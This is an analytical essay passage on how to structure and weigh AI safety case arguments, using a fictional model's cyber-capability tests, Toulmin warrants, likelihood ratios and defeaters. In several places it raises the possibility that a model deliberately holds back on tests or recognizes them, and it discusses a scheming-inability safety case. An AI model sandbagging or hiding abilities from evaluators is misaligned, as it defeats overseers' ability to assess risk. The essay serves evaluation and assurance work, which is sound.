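The step to item 15 is the weakest. Goemans and colleagues include personalized phishing emails among the methods of attack, and a model that cannot break into a server may still write a convincing email. No other item in the key list addresses this objection. The developer should either test Wren on phishing or exclude phishing from the top claim.

The step to item 3 depends on one employee of a company that wants to release the model. Even an honest engineer might have exported the wrong set of runs. The developer could address these doubts by storing every run where the test team cannot edit or delete it and giving an outsider the full set. This would appear on the chart as a corroborating triangle to the right of item 3.

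The step to item 13 uses a trial with human beginners, and a recent example shows how such a trial can mislead. AISI commissioned the research organization RAND to run one between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which half of the 157 participants had access to leading AI models of 2025. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains from AI access were not statistically significant. A developer could have cited these results as evidence that such models gave novices little help.

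RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model act as an agent, running newer models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The prompts required no real knowledge of security. Because RAND changed both the models and the way of using them, we can't tell from the retest how much each change contributed. Still, a trial in which people chat with a model is poor support for a claim about people who run it as an agent. Goemans and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They recommended automated tests alongside human trials, because someone could build an agent more capable than a person using the model directly. For Wren, the developer would have to show that items 1 and 2 came from tests with a good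 agent.

RAND's trial also raises two questions about item 12: whether Wren refused to answer any of the novices, and whether the trial of Wren was large enough. Half of RAND's participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them at some point. An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so the novices in item 12 should have used a version of Wren that did not refuse. As for size, with 8 successes out of 40 in each group, the estimated gain is zero, but the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. RAND estimated a gain of 18 points for novices on its easiest attack, so the trial of Wren could easily miss a gain nearly that large.

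One weak step can make a long argument unreliable. Schum calls this kind of reasoning cascaded inference, and each link is a separate source of uncertainty. Suppose the step to item 15 holds with probability 0.6 and the other eight steps each hold with probability 0.99, given that the earlier steps hold. The whole argument then works with probability 0.99⁸ × 0.6, or about 0.55. Making the other eight steps certain would raise this only to 0.60, whereas improving the weak step to 0.8 would raise it to about 0.74. Wren could still be harmless if the argument fails, so these figures are not the probability that Wren is harmless.

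### How much a failed test is worth

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true once the developer has supported it, and leave probabilities to later work. In the step to item 8, probabilities would measure how strongly a failed test supports the claim that Wren lacks apprentice-level skill. Suppose a model without the skill would fail a test, meaning score below the threshold, with probability 0.95, since it might occasionally pass by luck or because it had seen the answers in training. If a model with the skill would fail with probability 0.10, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5 to 1, in favour of the claim.

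That calculation takes item 7 for granted. Now suppose there is a 15% chance that the test could not have brought out the skill at all, perhaps because the software garbled Wren's commands. With that flaw, Wren would fail whether or not it had the skill. The two probabilities become:

P(fail, if the skill is absent) = 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.9575

P(fail, if the skill is present) = 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.235

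The ratio falls to about 4.1 to 1, less than half of what it was. Nearly all of the drop comes from the second line, because a capable model is now more than twice as likely to fail. The general version of Schum's formula for a single witness gives the same result if the test is treated as a witness who never misses a real failure but wrongly reports one 15% of the time.

Wren failed two tests, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. If a flaw in one test had nothing to do with a flaw in the other, the developer could multiply the two ratios and get about 16.6 to 1. But the same team ran both tests with the same software, so if the software garbled the commands in one, it probably did so in the other. If the flaw is always in both tests or in neither, the sums are:

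P(both fail, if the skill is absent) = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.95² = 0.917

P(both fail, if the skill is present) = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10² = 0.1585

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Wren lacks the skill, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One failed test, certainly sound | 9.5 | 90% |
| One failed test, 15% chance of a flaw | 4.1 | 80% |
| Two failed tests, independent flaws | 16.6 | 94% |
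| Two failed tests, shared flaw | 5.8 | 85% |

The second test raises the ratio only from 4.1 to 5.8. Further tests with the same flaw would add little, because the ratio could never exceed 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7. Reducing the chance of the shared flaw from 15% to 5% would raise the ratio for the two existing tests to about 15. So the developer would do better to check the software, or to hire a second team that uses its own software, than to write another 50 tasks.

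Wren's second test adds nothing if the first was faulty, whereas the second of the two witnesses against Sacco added nothing if the first was right.

In the 2024 template, Goemans and colleagues use extra training on worked solutions as evidence both that the testers tried hard enough and that the model was not hiding its skill. They acknowledge that the training may fail to bring out an ability if the worked solutions are poor. That would weaken the support for both claims.

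The 15% figure is a judgment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that outsiders will find it hard to trust a developer's argument if they cannot reproduce its probabilities. The paper proposes using language models as the experts in a variation on the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling expert opinions. That might make the estimates easier to reproduce, but several copies of one model could make the same mistake, just as Wren's two tests could share a flaw.

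### The same argument as a CAE tree

Goemans and colleagues draw their template in CAE and use two main kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. A side-claim states an assumption that the step needs. In that style, the argument about Wren might look like this:

- Claim: Wren gives a novice no material help with known kinds of cyberattack.
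  - Argument by decomposition: consider the easiest kind of attack first. Side-claim: a model that cannot help with this kind cannot help with the others.
  - Claim: Wren does not help a novice find and exploit weaknesses.
    - Argument by substitution: use test tasks in place of real attacks. Side-claim: the tasks and the threshold are adequate.
    - Claim: Wren scores below apprentice level at finding weaknesses. Evidence: 3 of 50 tasks solved.
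    - Claim: Wren scores below apprentice level at exploiting weaknesses. Evidence: 2 of 50 tasks solved.
    - Side-claim: the testers brought out all of Wren's ability. Evidence: a report on prompts, tools and training.

The tree is much easier to take in than a list of 16 propositions and nine generalizations. The side-claims also prompt the developer to ask whether the parts of the argument add up to the whole, a question that has no standard place on a Wigmore chart. But Goemans and colleagues leave several of these side-claims as assumptions without evidence, including the claim that they have identified all the main sources of underelicitation.

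The tree shows the scores but not that they came from an employee of the company that wants to release Wren. It also doesn't show how the company kept the logs or whether anyone could have changed them. The two scores look like independent evidence, although one team produced both with the same software.

Developers can add all this to a tree if they think of it. Buhl and colleagues want developers to explain in detail how they produced and verified each item of evidence, and Goemans and colleagues call for independent review of the test transcripts. GSN has boxes for context, assumptions and justifications, where a developer could record the same facts. Newer safety cases also state more of their reasoning. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), for example, includes a trial case for a coding agent, with separate entries for warrants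 and for the doubts that could undo a claim. The advantage of Wigmore's method is that it makes provenance hard to forget, because a square stands for a particular person's statement.

Wigmore charts also make irrelevant evidence easier to spot. *A comparison of graphical methods in the case of the murder of Meredith Kercher* (Dawid, Dotto and colleagues, 2024) charts evidence about a kitchen knife from the first trial of Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito, whom Italy's highest court cleared in 2015. Of the roughly 50 items, 20 were irrelevant to whether the knife was consistent with the victim's wounds. Charting also exposed a missing step. A defence expert had testified that the murder weapon entered the main wound at least two or three times, which mattered only if it suggested a smaller knife, so the researchers added that proposition. A developer who charts a long report on a model's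 tests might also find irrelevant evidence and missing steps.

A Wigmore chart is less useful for shared flaws. A careful reader of the key list will notice that one engineer produced items 1 and 2, but the chart does not show how much this reduces their combined weight. A Bayesian network is better for this. An arrow in the network means that the probability of one thing depends on another, so leaving an arrow out amounts to a claim of independence. Dawid and colleagues drew a network for the same knife with no arrows between the statements of three experts, and they point out that this might be wrong if the experts had conferred. A network for Wren would have an entry for "the test software works", with arrows to both scores.

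The drawback is that every arrow eventually needs numbers. Dawid and colleagues left most of theirs unspecified and admit that choosing them is quite arbitrary. A developer can limit the problem by using a tree for the whole safety case, charting only the disputed steps, and calculating probabilities only where several tests might fail for the same reason.

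## Toulmin's model: grounds, warrants and backing

A CAE tree has a box for the argument between a claim and its evidence, but whoever draws the tree must decide what to write in it. The best-known account of what belongs there comes from Toulmin's book *The Uses of Argument*, first published in 1958. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the success of formal logic worried Toulmin, who wanted to persuade other philosophers that most good arguments look nothing like a proof in geometry. Philosophers were hostile at first. According to Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the model, its early admirers were specialists in law, psychology and speech communication, followed by computer scientists.

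### The six parts

Toulmin built his model from questions that a challenger might ask. Suppose someone makes the claim that Harry is a British subject. The challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?", and the speaker replies that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin called facts like this data, and later grounds.

A challenger who accepts the fact can still ask, "How do you get there?" The speaker then needs a general rule, called the warrant, such as "A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject." More facts would not help, because the same question would arise about each of them. If the challenger doubts the rule too, the speaker can point to its backing, which is the statutes on British nationality.

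The rule has exceptions. Harry's parents may both have been foreigners, or he may have become an American. Toulmin called these conditions of rebuttal. Because of them, the speaker should add a qualifier and say only that Harry is "presumably" British. Other warrants allow other qualifiers. In another of Toulmin's examples, Petersen is a Swede, so he is "almost certainly" not a Roman Catholic.

Toulmin separates two kinds of fact that a list of premises would run together. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not foreigners removes one exception, and so strengthens the presumption, but would prove very little by itself. Wren's low scores are like the first fact, and a report that the test software worked is like the second. (Toulmin was unclear about whether a rebuttal only cancels the warrant or also supports the opposite conclusion,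 and later writers separate the two.)

### Why Toulmin chose the law as his pattern

Since Aristotle, logicians had mostly divided arguments into premises and conclusions. Toulmin thought this too crude. He pointed out that people in court testify about events, interpret statutes, claim exemption from them and plead for leniency, and that a lawyer has to tell these apart to follow the case. In one of his examples, a prosecutor argues that Wilkinson broke the Road Traffic Acts. The grounds are that two policemen timed him at 45 miles per hour in a built-up area, and the warrant is that a man proved to have driven faster than 30 in such an area has committed an offence. Wilkinson's lawyer could dispute the timing, which is a question of fact, or what the Acts prohibit, which is a question of law. Toulmin saw this legal distinction as a special case of the one between grounds and warrants.

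Toulmin thought mathematics was a poor model for other arguments because few of them resemble it. Even an argument that looks like pure deduction may not be one, such as "Jack's sisters all have red hair and Anne is his sister, so her hair must be red." Unless all the sisters are in the room, the speaker is relying on having seen them before, and Anne may have dyed her hair since. Toulmin called an argument analytic if the backing already contains the conclusion, and substantial if the conclusion goes beyond the backing. Nearly all practical arguments are substantial. A safety case is substantial because the developer tests Wren before release and makes a claim about the months that follow.

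The kind of backing a warrant needs also varies by field. Toulmin compared three warrants with the same grammatical form: a whale will be a mammal, a Bermudan will be a Briton, and a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. Zoologists back the first with a system of classification, lawyers back the second with statutes, and the third rests on statistics about religion. So a reviewer who asks for a warrant's backing has to know which kind would count.

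This matters for AI because someone could back a rule about failed tests with a record of how often models that failed turned out to lack the ability, which resembles the statistics about Saudis. They could also back it with a regulation under which a model that fails a certain test counts as safe, which resembles the nationality statutes. Such a regulation would settle what the developer is allowed to do, but it couldn't make a model harmless the way an act of Parliament can make Bermudans British. Someone who wanted to know whether the model is in fact harmless would still need the record.

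### How a warrant differs from a premise and a generalization

A warrant is the rule by which a conclusion follows from the premises. Many textbooks present it as a second kind of premise, which Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues defeats the purpose of the idea. The same sentence can serve as a premise or as a warrant. "All the children in this class have been vaccinated" may be a report of what someone found in the records, or a rule that lets a teacher infer that any given child in the class has had the vaccine.

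Three critics of Toulmin objected that in practice nobody can tell grounds from warrants. In response, Hitchcock randomly sampled 50 arguments from books in a university library and had no difficulty finding a warrant distinct from the grounds in 49 of them. He did the sorting himself, so the exercise shows that a specialist can make the distinction, but it is weaker evidence that two reviewers of a safety case would agree on it.

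Hitchcock's more useful finding for reviewers is that most arguments fit several warrants. For example, people argue that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The warrant might be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, or that anything no more dangerous than some legal thing should be. Hitchcock concludes that it is usually a mistake to ask which warrant the speaker "really" assumed, and that a critic should ask whether any warrant that would support the inference is justified. A developer can spare the reviewer this search by stating the warrant.

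People can easily write down a ground when they mean to give a warrant. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a guide to building assurance cases for data-driven technology, illustrates warrants with a knock at the door. The claim is that a friend is very likely there, and the warrant offered is that the friend is due at this time. Toulmin would probably have counted that as another ground. The warrant would be a general rule, something like "a knock at the hour when a visitor is due usually comes from the visitor", and a doubter would want to examine that rule.

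The lawyer's generalization is closer to a warrant. But a generalization is a belief about how things usually go, whereas a warrant is defined by its role in an argument. The rule about Bermudans is a warrant but not a generalization, because it rests on a statute and would hold even if nobody had ever been born in Bermuda. Toulmin's model also has a place for backing, whereas lawyers often leave a generalization to the jury's common sense. When Wigmore did allow a generalization on a chart because an expert had testified in support of it, Toulmin would have called that testimony backing.

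### From Toulmin to CAE

Toulmin's model entered safety engineering largely through the firm Adelard. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra write in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that Adelard based its method on Toulmin's work and on its own experience, including early assessment in the 1980s of the protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They match a claim in CAE to Toulmin's claim, evidence to his grounds, and the argument to his warrant and backing combined. They see a similar match with GSN. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces every notation for safety arguments to Toulmin.

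CAE reduces Toulmin's six parts to three. It has no basic box for the qualifier or the rebuttal, and because the warrant and backing share a box, a developer can fill it with a warrant alone. The middle box for model M looks complete, but it gives no support for its rule about models that fail the test tasks. Bishop and colleagues often found software safety cases in which the link between evidence and claim was tenuous.

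Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, wanted industries with major accident hazards to use all six parts. They complained that companies described their safety management systems at length without arguing that the systems would work. Often the only argument was the implicit one that a system adapted from an international standard must be good. Following Toulmin's later textbook, Conlin and colleagues held that an argument needs the first four parts in order to be sound, and a qualifier and rebuttals in order to be strong.

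### From "failed the tests" to "lacks the ability"

Here is the step in Wren's case that leads to item 8 of the key list, written out in full. Both Wren and the record of older models are fictional.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Grounds | Wren solved 5 of 100 tasks, far fewer than any apprentice. Better prompts, more tools and extra training had stopped raising the scores. |
| Warrant | A model that scores far below a skill threshold after thorough coaching may be taken to lack that skill. |
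| Backing | The developer retested 30 older models that had failed in this way. Newer methods brought 3 of them above the threshold. |
| Qualifier | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Unless Wren refused many tasks, held back on purpose or met faulty software. |
| Claim | Wren lacks the skill to do the tasks at apprentice level. |

The backing determines the qualifier. The rule failed for 3 of 30 models, or 10%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be as high as a quarter, which supports "probably" but not "almost certainly". Even 10% may be too low, because the retests could reveal only the skills that the newer methods brought out, and some of the other 27 models may also have had the skill.

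The developer's record is itself an argument, with its own weak points. In *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, Bex and Prakken present a formal version of the model in which one argument can support the warrant of another. In their example, a survey finds that fewer than 2% of a sample of Swedes are Roman Catholic, which supports the rule about Swedes unless the sample was biased. The sample of 30 models could be biased too. If all of them were weaker than Wren, and none could recognize a test, the record would provide little evidence about a model that can.

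In *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, Cassano and Maibaum analyse an argument about the system that shuts down an overheating reactor. An engineer says that the system works because it passed adequate tests, and that any fault would have proved the tests inadequate, which they are not. Cassano and Maibaum call this potentially fallacious unless someone has established by other means that the tests are adequate. A developer would be reasoning the same way if they skipped the record and argued that such careful tests would have shown the skill if Wren had it. To check the tests, the developer could take a model known to have the skill, train it to hide the skill, and give it to testers who don't know which models are hiding something. The share of such models that still failed the tests would be a direct estimate, for that kind of hiding only, of how often a capable model fails. The calculation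 for Wren simply set this figure at 0.10.

### Should the warrant become a premise?

Some safety engineers prefer to turn the warrant into a premise. Natural language deductivism is a standard for arguments in ordinary language under which the writer adds premises until the conclusion follows necessarily. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield adopted it for their method of building safety cases, and their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), permits inductive steps only "if absolutely necessary". Another project, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), traces its deductive approach to Wigmore and Toulmin, even though Toulmin wrote his book against the idea that every serious argument can take deductive form.

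*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* illustrates the approach with a hypothetical extension of the 2024 cyber template, in which a developer claims that it could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover the stages of this work, but they don't guarantee the seven-day limit because time could pass between stages. The paper therefore adds a side-claim that the stages follow each other without delay. The conclusion then follows by two elementary rules. The first combines separate claims into one, and the second, modus ponens, derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". The side-claim also gives reviewers a specific point to challenge, since handovers are a likely place for delay.

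Steps from evidence to a claim can't be deductive, so the method lets the developer proceed as if the claim were true once the weight of the evidence passes a threshold. A high probability alone doesn't show that the evidence was weighty, because a claim already considered 95% likely would pass a 90% threshold even with worthless evidence. One suggested measure of weight is therefore the rise in the claim's probability. A single failed test with a 15% chance of a flaw raised the probability of the claim about Wren's skill from 50% to 80%, a rise of 0.30.

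The classic reply to turning every warrant into a premise is Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The two characters discuss a step in Euclid. Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing (B), so the two sides are equal to each other (Z). The Tortoise accepts A and B but sees no reason to accept Z, so Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still asks why it should accept Z. Achilles then adds D, which states that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise can ask the same question after each new premise, so Achilles never finishes adding them.

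The usual moral drawn from Lewis Carroll's regress is that at some point a person has to follow a rule instead of adding another premise. Pavese (2021) thinks this account has difficulties, and argues in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments* that the regress arises because arguments by their nature presuppose things. On either view, adding premises can never end the regress.

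Still, the safety engineers can limit the problem posed by Carroll's regress if they leave two simple rules of logic, which hardly anyone disputes, as rules and turn everything else into premises, including the rule about failed tests. The better objection is to the premises they would then write. Hitchcock points out that the weakest premise that makes an argument valid merely rules out the grounds being true while the conclusion is false. For Wren, this premise is "if Wren failed these tests, it lacks the skill". A reviewer could check a general rule on other models, but could check this premise only by finding out whether Wren has the skill, which was the original question.

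The developer could write the general rule into the argument, but "Every model that fails after thorough coaching lacks the skill" is false, as the 3 older models showed. "Nearly every model" may be true, but it supports only the conclusion that Wren probably lacks the skill, and the developer drops the "probably" once the step passes the threshold. Over a long argument, the doubt left out in this way can add up to a large amount. Users of Assurance 2.0 account for it by calculating confidence at a later stage. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a fragment with seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

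The deductive form works well when a developer breaks a claim into parts, because it exposes any gap between the parts and the whole claim. Toulmin's form is better for inferring an ability from test results, because the qualifier keeps the doubt visible and the reviewer can ask what backs the warrant.

### What backs the rules of AI evaluation?

Asking for backing can start another regress. If Smith challenges Jones's warrant, Jones may defend it with an argument that needs a second warrant, which Smith can challenge too. Toulmin answered, in a passage Bex and Prakken quote, that "some warrants must be accepted provisionally" if people are to argue at all. Practitioners in an established field mostly agree on which ones, so a lawyer, for example, can cite a statute without defending Parliament's right to pass laws.

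Critics object that this gives specialists too much power, because if a field sets its own standards for arguments, outsiders seem to have no basis for criticizing them. The worry is greater in AI, where the people who test a model often work for the company that wants to release it. James Freeman, whose view Hitchcock and Verheij summarize, adds that Toulmin never made clear what counts as a field or why we may take some warrants for granted. Freeman would classify warrants by whether people establish their reliability through reason alone, observation, institutional rules or value judgments. Under this scheme, the rule about failed tests needs observations, which anyone can ask to see, whether or not AI evaluation has become a proper field. Hitchcock also gives up the strong version of Toulmin's claim, because many everyday warrants are rough generalizations that belong to no field.

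Warrants in AI evaluation have little institutional backing. Engineers can cite ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software to show how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. In 2025 *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found no such standard for frontier AI, so developers had to decide for themselves how much was enough. It describes a possible remedy from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which an industry committee would standardize a common piece of reasoning along with the evidence and side-claims it requires. A developer could then cite the committee's work and would only have to show that it applied to their model.

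The actual observations are less complete than the developer's hypothetical record of 30 models. The usual practice of improving prompts and training until scores level off supports the claim that those methods can't raise scores further, which is weaker than the claim that no method can. RAND's retest of its cyberattack challenges with AI agents documented the failure of a related rule, "if novices with AI can't do it, AI gives little help." A developer who had relied on that rule would have been wrong within months. The retest is useful for writing rebuttals, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such rules fail.

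Conlin and colleagues observed that an argument can be no stronger than the science that supports it. Engineers can predict more confidently when a steel structure will fail than how a team will handle a complex problem. AI evaluation is probably closer to predicting the team's behavior for now, because developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it. Its backing also goes out of date quickly, as the knowledge of Anne's hair did. A record of how well tests worked on last year's models is evidence about this year's only if the new models fail tests for the same reasons, and a model that recognizes a test may fail for a new reason.

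Developers could improve on this without waiting for a committee. They could publish each case where a later method revealed an ability their earlier tests had missed, along with the number of models they retested. Even a rough rate, such as 3 in 30, would give a reviewer some basis for choosing between "probably" and "almost certainly".

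## Rebuttals and defeaters: recording reasons for doubt

Toulmin's model has one box for everything that could go wrong with an argument. For Wren, that box contained "unless Wren refused many tasks, held back on purpose or met faulty software". A reviewer would want to know which part of the argument each problem would weaken, whether anyone had looked into it, and what they found. Safety engineers record such problems as defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

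### Kinds of defeater

The American philosopher John Pollock gave separate names to the two things a Toulmin rebuttal might do. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, date the distinction to 1987, though Pollock had written on the subject since 1967. They credit safety researchers with adding a third kind, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to doubt the evidence itself.

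*Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, illustrates three kinds of defeater with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false, as when Tweety is a penguin. An undercutting defeater leaves the premise true but makes the conclusion uncertain, as when Tweety is a chick of a species that flies. An undermining defeater shows that the premise is false, as when Tweety is a bat. In that case the claim would still be true, because bats fly, but the argument would no longer support it.

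Here are the same kinds of defeater for the claim that Wren lacks the skill to do the test tasks at apprentice level.

| Kind | Example | What the developer must do if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | An outside tester gets Wren to solve 20 of the 50 tasks of each kind, when the apprentices' threshold was 15. | Withdraw the claim and rely on safeguards, or keep Wren unreleased. |
| Undercutting | Wren refused most of the tasks, so its scores reflect its willingness more than its skill. | Repeat the tests with a version of Wren that does not refuse. |
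| Undermining | The engineer exported the log of an earlier, weaker version of Wren. | Find the right log, or run the tests again. |

The distinction matters because a critic can show that the tests were worthless without showing that Wren is dangerous. If Wren would have refused the tasks whether or not it had the skill, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1, and a reviewer should return to the odds they gave before the test that Wren lacks the skill. The outside tester's result would push the odds below that level.

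Some doubts belong to more than one kind. The possibility that Wren can recognize a test undercuts the argument, but proof that it held back would also count against the claim, because it would show that Wren had more skill than it displayed. Sources also classify defeaters differently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has only two kinds, and calls a defeater undercutting if it gives a reason to doubt the claim without supporting the opposite.

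Reviewers have marked up at least one real AI safety case in this way. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists the defeaters that outside reviewers found in the argument's logic. Two of them checked separate branches, criticized each other's work and labelled each defeater with the number of the claim it challenged. Their first defeater concerned the top claim, "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind's reasoning covered only harm through scheming, and only in a particular setting inside the company. This is an undercutting defeater because the broad claim might be true, but the evidence does not establish it. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim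 or adding arguments about the other routes to harm.

An undercutting defeater can also concern a company's conduct. A developer using the 2024 cyber template could rehearse the promised shutdown to show that it works. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that a successful rehearsal loses its value if there is evidence that the company might not follow its emergency protocol. The paper notes that a company might not follow it because developers have an incentive to avoid shutdowns.

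### Building confidence by removing doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had set out their approach, now known as eliminative argumentation, at greater length in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). The writer of a safety case looks for every reason to doubt a claim, then tries to remove each one with evidence or further argument. Confidence in the claim grows as doubts are removed. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

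The approach goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. A passed test is therefore meaningful only when the developer can say which doubt it removes.

In the 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues examine the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They ask what could be wrong with each of the two pieces of evidence for it.

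| Evidence | Doubt | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reviewed the keypad and found no ambiguities. | They reviewed a design that is no longer current. | Yes |
| | Their review process was poor. | Yes |
| Logs show no errors by users. | The logs are inaccurate. | Yes |
| | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. | Yes |
| | The users were not typical. | No |
| | The conditions of use were not typical. | No |

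Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6 and read it as "four out of six". They call it a Baconian probability, drawing on Schum and on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who had revived Bacon's idea. They call ordinary probability Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal. They insist that 4|6 is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the chance that the claim is true.

The reason is easy to see with Wren. Suppose a reviewer raises six doubts about the claim that Wren lacks the skill:

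- The engineer exported the wrong log.
- The apprentices who set the threshold were unusually good.
- The extra training used poor examples.
- Wren refused many tasks.
- Wren held back on purpose.
- The test software was faulty.

The developer removes five of the six doubts, leaving only the possibility that the software was faulty, so the score is 5|6. If the reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that the software was faulty, there is a 40% chance that Wren's scores are no evidence of Wren's skill. The developer's score would still be 5|6 if the reviewer put that chance at 1%, because it depends only on the number of doubts, not on how likely each one is.

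The developer can also change the score without any new evidence, by splitting one doubt into several. "The engineer exported the wrong log" could become three doubts, about whether the log has the right date, the right version of Wren and the right set of tasks. Removing all three would give 7|8. Read as a fraction, the score would rise from 0.83 to 0.88.

A probability of zero means that the claim is false, whereas 0|6 means that nobody has removed any of the six doubts yet. A probability of 5/6 that Wren lacks the skill also implies a probability of 1/6 that Wren has it, but a score of 5|6 for the first claim does not imply 1|6 for the second.

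So the score is not useful for ranking two safety cases, and Goodenough and colleagues do not recommend it for that. They say the second number is not very interesting, and that the important questions are which doubts remain and whether they deserve more work. The keypad's developer would now know to test the device on typical users in typical conditions.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether removing a doubt should raise a reviewer's confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. In Wren's case, the answer seems to depend on what the reviewer had assumed. A reviewer who fully trusted the test that Wren failed would be 90% sure that Wren lacked the skill, drop to 80% on hearing of a 15% chance that the test was flawed, and return to 90% once the developer ruled the flaw out. A reviewer who had allowed for that 15% chance from the start would stay at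 80% until the flaw was ruled out, then rise to 90%. Reviewers should assume that tests may have flaws, so removing a doubt should usually raise their confidence.

In the purest form of eliminative argumentation, the developer tries to refute the claim that the system is unsafe instead of supporting the claim that it is safe. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, illustrate how this changes the logic with a newly installed electric light. To show that the light works, an electrician must show that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A fault in any one of them would make the light faulty, so refuting "the light is faulty" means refuting every possible fault. They cite reports of success with this approach on real systems, including the one that protects the machinery of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They prefer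 positive arguments for most purposes, but think the negative form is useful against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is right.

### Replies to doubts: Dung's framework

A developer will usually answer a doubt, and a reviewer may then doubt the answer. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a way to work out which arguments can still be accepted after such an exchange. His framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others, without regard to their content.

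Later writers express the result with labels, which Bloomfield and Rushby find more intuitive than Dung's own definitions. An argument is "in" if every argument that attacks it is "out", so an argument that nothing attacks is in. An argument is "out" if at least one argument that attacks it is in. Any other argument is "undecided".

Take an exchange about Wren with four arguments.

- S: Wren failed the tests, so it lacks the skill.
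- D: The tests were too weak to bring out the skill. (This attacks S.)
- R: An independent team tested Wren and got the same result. (This attacks D.)
- U: That team reused the first team's tools. (This attacks R.)

To find the labels, start with the argument that nothing attacks and work back towards S.

| Arguments on record | U | R | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | | | | in |
| S and D | | | in | out |
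| S, D and R | | in | out | in |
| S, D, R and U | in | out | in | out |

In the last row, nothing attacks U, so U is in. R is out because U attacks it. R was the only argument against D, so D is in again and S is out. The developer can no longer rely on S, even though nobody has said anything new about S itself. The developer can also see from the record where to make a repair. If the second team repeated its work with its own tools, the developer would have an answer to U, and S would be back in.

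Some exchanges have no clear winner. Suppose two laboratories disagree about whether Wren has the skill, and each reports that the other's equipment was faulty, so each report attacks the other. The rules allow a reader to accept either report and reject the other, or to leave both undecided. The cautious choice is to leave both undecided, which leaves S undecided too, because one of the reports attacks it.

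Dung's framework has limits that matter for safety. "Out" means only that S has lost its support, not that Wren has the skill. The labels also don't reflect how strong an argument is. U puts R out altogether, although a second test with a shared flaw still has some value, as it did in the earlier calculation for Wren. Until someone answers it, an idle guess defeats a claim as completely as a proven fault does.

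Bloomfield and Rushby see no direct use for the framework in safety cases, because it helps people decide what to accept while arguments still conflict, and they want engineers to settle the conflicts before anyone uses the system. This is a good reason not to release Wren based on a label, but a weaker reason to ignore the framework during a review, when the arguments do conflict and people easily lose track of which replies still hold.

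### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, requires a finished safety case to be "indefeasible", meaning that the developer has considered and answered objections so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Rushby (2017) had already described this standard in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* by comparing defeaters with hazards. He said engineers should look for everything that could go wrong with the argument as hard as they look for everything that could go wrong with the system. The 2020 manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, accordingly calls for a systematic search for defeaters.

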